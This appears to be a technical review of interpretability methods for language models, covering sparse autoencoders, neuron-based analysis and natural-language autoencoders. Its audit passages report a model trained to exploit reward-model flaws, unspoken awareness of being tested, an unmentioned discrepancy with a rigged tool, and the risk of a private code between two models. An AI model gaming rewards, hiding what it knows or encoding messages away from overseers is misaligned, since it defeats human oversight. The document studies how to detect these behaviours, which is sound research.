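A feature's label score depends on when the feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with random decoders have trained encoders, so a high label score for them doesn't show that random firing patterns are easy to label. The version with a frozen encoder is a better test because its encoder weights are random. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, though that is still many for random weights. These features probably have clear labels because similar passages produce similar activation vectors, so a random direction with a high threshold will sometimes pick out a group of related passages.

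The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore rebuild activation vectors fairly well from mostly wrong features. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, because on Gemma the frozen TopK SAEs again performed close to the trained one.

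### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations and labelled 100 features from each SAE. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its features can't reflect learned computation.

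For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so repeats of the same word had different vectors, and scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

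A random model can produce features that are easy to label because it still gives each token a consistent starting vector. An SAE can learn a feature for the word "kill" from that alone. Random layers can also preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and only a few entries of z are not zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

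Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few are still active. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs. They did not establish which of the two effects explains the Pythia results.

The trained and random models did differ in a way that the label scores missed. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

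H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, counted over the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A feature that fires only on "kill" has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has H = 3. H rose in later layers of the trained models, so features became less tied to particular words, but it stayed low in all layers of the random models.

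### What a good label score proves

A good label score means the label helps predict which passages activate the feature. It doesn't mean that the model learned the feature during training or that later layers use it. If a feature for "kill" scores 0.9 in both a trained model and a model with random weights, the score gives no evidence about what the trained model computes.

Defenders of SAEs mostly accept the results but dispute how much they prove. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers thought Heap and colleagues' findings were valid but partly caused by the labelling pipeline. Both research teams also describe their work as a criticism of the tests. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture things in trained models that random models lack, and that average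 label scores can't reveal this difference.

A particular feature can still pass a stricter test. Under the definition that Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, part of a model represents a concept if it is both active when the concept appears in the input and able, when changed, to change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the model adds, and the model could no longer do simple sums without it.

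Label scores test only the first condition, while steering can test the second. Steering results also need to be compared with those from SAEs with random parts, which can do well on causal editing. Claude 3 Sonnet's addition feature comes close to meeting both conditions, because it fires on functions that add and can make the model treat multiplication as addition. Such examples may not be typical. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' findings in Llama 3.1 8B, they could steer with some features, but the results were sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context. They also struggled to distinguish features with similar themes.

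### What the SAE leaves out

Every activation vector is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error:

x = x̂ + e

For the fully trained SAE in the table, e accounts for 15 per cent of the variance. The features describe only x̂, so anything the model stores in e has no label or cluster.

When researchers steer a model, they often change one feature's activation, rebuild the vector and add the original error e back, so that the rest of the vector stays the same. This avoids damaging the model's output, but the steered model still relies on information that the SAE failed to capture.

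Without the reconstruction error e, the model's predictions get worse. OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The share of variance explained doesn't show how much worse the predictions will get.

Preserving the model's predictions doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features are right, either. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the soft-frozen SAEs preserved those predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs did.

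### Concepts stored as curves

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, but some concepts have more complicated shapes, such as curves and surfaces, which mathematicians call manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied several such concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled sentence templates with different values of a concept and plotted the activation vectors. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers moved a vector along the loop from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's output.

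An SAE can represent such a loop in more than one way. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. Three features with directions 120 degrees apart, like those for red, green and blue in the earlier example, can reconstruct all seven days. The table shows the activation of the feature that points towards Monday.

| Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
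|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

This feature is hard to label because the passages that activate it most strongly are about Sunday and Tuesday, so the label might leave out Monday. The SAE could instead have one feature for each day. These would be easy to label and would have a lower sparsity penalty, but their labels wouldn't show that the days form a loop.

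Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution "capture" and the second "shattering". They trained SAEs of five designs and found that all five spread each shape over many partly redundant features, rather than a compact group. They call this "dilution". For example, most SAEs represented calendar years using some features that each fired on years with the same last digit, along with features for the decade.

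The researchers think these shapes explain several known problems with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve in different ways, which would make features depend on the random seed. Strengthening one feature can push a vector off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. A feature that covers only part of a curve may also be hard to interpret on its own. The explanation is plausible for days and colours, but the researchers looked mainly at concepts with an obvious order or cycle, and it is unclear how many of a model's concepts have one.

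Curved concepts also make clustering harder. Features for different days may rarely fire together, and their decoder directions need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues therefore borrowed the Ising model from physics, which describes how often each combination of features occurs:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often the feature fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Grouping features with strong couplings of either sign can put the features for the seven days of the week together, while a method that groups only features that fire together would separate them.

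In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. When applied to a whole SAE, the method also found a group of features about uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. The researchers warn that the method is unreliable when features respond to several unrelated things.

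### Detecting a concept with a probe

If SAE features are the concepts that a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. They compared ordinary probes, trained on the activation vector of the last token, with probes trained on the SAE features that differed most between the two answers. Most SAE probes used 16 or 128 features.

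The researchers tested whether an SAE would help someone who already had ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe performed best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

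The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should overfit less than one that uses thousands of numbers. They tried as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, and training data with up to half of the answers flipped at random. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test text differed from the training text, for example in language.

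The labels did help explain some failures. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were, and a probe that kept only the top feature did slightly better on the altered test sentences, raising the AUC by 0.024.

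An SAE probe is at a built-in disadvantage because it can use only what the encoder has kept, while an ordinary probe can use anything in x. A concept may be spread over many features or lost in the error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than SAE features. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, though it released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

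### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways to make a model write about a chosen concept. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the user's instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of the three gives a score of 0, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into replies that make no sense. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

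Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result partly reflects poor labels and a poor choice of features. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted well whether the post had that tag. They also filtered the features by their effect on the output and tuned the steering strength for each one.

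Features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but still not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because LoRA's score comes from Wu and colleagues' tests, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too.

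The finding about labels is more important here because it is evidence that many features meet both of Ronge and colleagues' conditions, at least for common subjects. Removing the filter for effects on the output made little difference, so features that matched a tag in the input usually also made the model write about that subject.

Other work also suggests that AxBench underestimates SAEs. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes steering with a single reasoning feature at a strength that decreases with each token. This avoided the repeated words that constant steering often causes and worked better than adding the average difference between two sets of activation vectors. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, careful steering with an Eiffel Tower feature also worked better than AxBench suggests, but a simple instruction in the system prompt worked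 even better.

A feature can reflect what the model computes even if steering with it works less well than prompting. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting has an advantage over any method that alters activations. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for testing labels than for running a product.

### Do more interpretable features steer better?

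Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each an average label score and an average AxBench steering score. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The relation depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50 but slightly negative among those with an L0 of about 520, although the negative figure could easily be due to chance.

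The researchers then looked for the features that steer best. They strengthened one feature at a time and measured the change in

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens and pⱼ is the probability of token j. A large change in C means that the feature makes the model much more or much less certain about what comes next. Choosing features by this measure improved steering scores by about 53 per cent over an earlier selection method. Among SAEs steered with these features, the correlation with label scores disappeared.

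These results mean that a researcher can't choose an SAE for steering by its label scores alone. They compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better.

### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Probing and steering tests start with a known concept. Researchers can train a probe if they have examples of the concept, or write a prompt if they can describe it. An SAE is more likely to be useful when they don't know what to look for, because it provides thousands of possible concepts without needing examples.

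Jiang and colleagues used SAEs in this way in December 2025, comparing the features active in different collections of text. They found larger differences with SAEs than by having language models read the texts and describe how they differed, at between an eighth and half of the cost. For example, they found that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models.

The method takes little compute, partly because each feature needs to be labelled only once. Each new document then needs only one pass through the model and the SAE to be checked for every feature. A language model that reads the documents directly may have to read them again for each new question.

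A feature can also be useful for discovery even if it misses too many cases to be a good detector. Suppose a feature fires on only 30 per cent of the replies that ask for clarification. If that rate is the same for every model, a model that asks for clarification twice as often will activate the feature about twice as often, and a researcher will notice the difference.

Whether the language model uses a feature matters less when the aim is to compare two collections of text, because a feature that reflects only the text can still give the right answer. An auditor who wants to know why a model behaved badly does need to know this, because a feature that reflects only the prompt may have had no part in the behaviour.

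SAEs are not always necessary for discovery, either. Kantamneni and colleagues first thought SAEs were especially good at revealing mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, but then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs.

A search over so many features will also produce false leads. If a researcher compares two collections that don't really differ, and tests 65,536 features at the 1 per cent significance level, about 655 will appear to differ by chance. A stricter threshold removes most of these, but a real difference may still have the wrong label. The researcher can check a promising lead by writing down the suspected difference and having people or a language model look for it in new documents, without using the feature.

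## Are there better things to label than sparse autoencoder features?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to label. But SAE features depend on the random seed, the dictionary width and the L0, and they leave part of every activation vector unexplained. Work from 2026 offers two alternatives. Researchers can go back to labelling the model's own neurons, or they can give up fixed units and have a language model describe each activation vector in words.

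### A second look at neurons

The neurons at issue are the units in a transformer's MLP blocks. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each neuron calculates an activation

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. Here x is the input to the block, and g, u and w are vectors that stay fixed after training. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the neuron does little unless g · x is positive. The sign of u · x then determines whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it. Researchers call these two possibilities the neuron's "poles" and often label them separately.

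In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped present that evidence in *Zoom In* in 2020. Besides the neuron for cats and cars, *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to be spread over several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

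Both examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller versions had more general neurons, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, whereas the superposition hypothesis would predict that a network short of neurons packs unrelated things together.

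The evidence for language models is more tentative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In OpenAI's labelling project the same year, only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

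Part of this difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as ordinary expansion to related patterns, but a labelling model might assign the neuron two subjects, spelling and home repair. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron with one pole that responded to ships and another that responded to tax law would count as two clean units. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

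*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several tests that researchers use for whether a unit has a single meaning, such as whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs, fits a short description or plays a single causal role. A unit can pass one test and fail another. For example, the "do it yourself" neuron might play a single role in the model while firing on text that no sorting model would put in one category.

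### Tests on a current language model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

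They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with random text.
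- **Simulation:** The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- **Writing new text:** Text based on the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

As with SAE labels, a neuron's label can have a high detection score and still produce many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires in ordinary text. The third test is stronger evidence that the descriptions capture something the neurons respond to, although a few very high activations don't show that a neuron fires on all matching text. Agents that can run experiments may write better labels than the single prompts behind most public SAE labels, so any difference in scores would partly reflect the labelling methods.

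inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed on a token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. It also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron.

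In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. An SAE with an L0 of 60 would give a researcher only 60 labels to read for each token at a layer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because inserting such an SAE at every layer would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9 per cent. Still, a researcher can have far too many labels to read even when a model uses only a small share of its neurons.

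The same study found that the model from Goodfire's test was less sparse than the original figure suggests, because Tigges and colleagues had left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Including its neurons raised the share of neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, or to 12 per cent with a more efficient way of choosing which to keep.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection, that descriptions may work on familiar text and fail where an auditor most needs them. The post proposes testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

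### What a neuron adds

Most neuron labels describe the text that makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also looks at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. Its automatic label, based on activating text, does not mention John.

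In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

The 1 per cent figure does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons fire on one subject. The John neuron passes this test, but its activating passages could go into either a religion or a computer security cluster, and a label based on its output would put it with names. As with SAE features, researchers need evidence from both activating passages and output before they assign a neuron to a cluster.

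The test also relies on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's output by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and describe a more reliable version of the lens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison needs no dictionary because each neuron keeps its position during fine-tuning, even if its function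 changes.

### What would follow for SAEs

If these results hold up, they weaken the case for training SAEs on MLP neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. A trained model's neurons are fixed, but an SAE's features depend on the seed, width and L0 the researcher chooses. The neurons' contributions also add up exactly to the MLP's output, whereas an SAE leaves some reconstruction error.

Even if MLP neurons were clean, there would still be a case for using SAEs on the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons but only 5,376 residual-stream dimensions, or about 248 neurons per dimension. The neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles, so their contributions can overlap in the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons,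 partly because the stream has a greater need for compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

Most labelling studies that use Gemma Scope, including Chopra's, work with residual-stream features, so they may still need SAEs. Neuron labels also leave out attention, which adds its own output to the stream, so even a complete and accurate set would cover only part of what the model does.

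### A description for each activation

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of active features with a passage of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. The loss is

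loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training has two stages:

1. **Warm-up.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the vectors from the summaries. This usually explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance.
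2. **Joint training.** The verbalizer writes new descriptions and learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the warm-up produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the researchers reordered the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

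Editing a description can also change what the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", descriptions at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

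### What the descriptions found in audits

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

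Researchers can also use NLAs to look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed this awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The share was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

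These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness. If mentions were independent, a rate of 0.35 per cent per description would flag 16 per cent of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations shows that the method doesn't flag everything, but the figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model believes it is in one. In a blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the sampled descriptions than in the model's own words.

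The researchers also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. The model had learned dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

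SAEs didn't reliably help. Their features revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. However, the comparison favours NLAs in one respect. Both tools were trained on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on documents about the supposed flaws. Its verbalizer could therefore use what it had learned from those documents. That may help an auditor, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a description comes from the activation vector.

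### Invented detail

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. In the rabbit example, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage did not mention.

A false detail can survive training because it may still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle moves the rebuilt vector towards Korean history, which brings it closer to the original than leaving the detail out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. Deleting a false but related claim also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims were true, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

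Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred on nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, because they could check those against the text itself, which isn't possible for a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone.

One audit got around this problem by using SAE features to help test an explanation drawn from NLA descriptions. A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers found that an SAE feature for numbers ending in 91 had fired while the model was still reading the question. They also found that the model relied more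 on this earlier answer than on the tool's result.

### Neurons, features and descriptions compared

A feature's label applies wherever the feature fires, so one error can affect thousands of tokens, but correcting it once corrects them all. An NLA writes a new description each time, so the description can be much more specific, but there is no shared label to correct. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so it can describe the same vector differently a second time.

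| | Neurons | SAE features | NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable units | Fixed within a model and its fine-tuned copies, though their functions can change | Fixed within one dictionary, but dependent on seed, width and L0 | None |
| Cost | No dictionary to train, but over a million neurons to label in a large model | One dictionary to train and label, then little cost per token | Two language models to train, then about 500 words or word pieces of output per vector |
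| Checkability | Activation tests and switching neurons off | The same tests, but the reconstruction error has no labels | Easy for claims about the text, difficult for claims about the model's reasoning |
| Clustering | Possible, with a base rate for each cluster, but input and output may suggest different clusters | Possible, with a base rate, but cluster sizes depend on the dictionary | Possible for descriptions of particular tokens, but not for parts of the model |

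The compute an NLA needs makes it less practical for some uses than others. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage of training took 16 high-end GPUs a day and a half. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would then require about 5 million tokens of output, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for monitoring a whole training run. But researchers studying fine-tuning could use an NLA to describe the activation vectors on 1,000 sampled tokens before and after training, then sort the descriptions into clusters. The descriptions would take about a million tokens of output.

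Such a study would answer a different question from Chopra's. If 10 per cent of the descriptions concerned code before fine-tuning and 20 per cent did afterwards, this would suggest that the model represented code on more of the sampled tokens. It would not show whether any code features had changed, or how many. The researcher would also need to check that the NLA worked equally well on both versions of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions, but they did not study this carefully.
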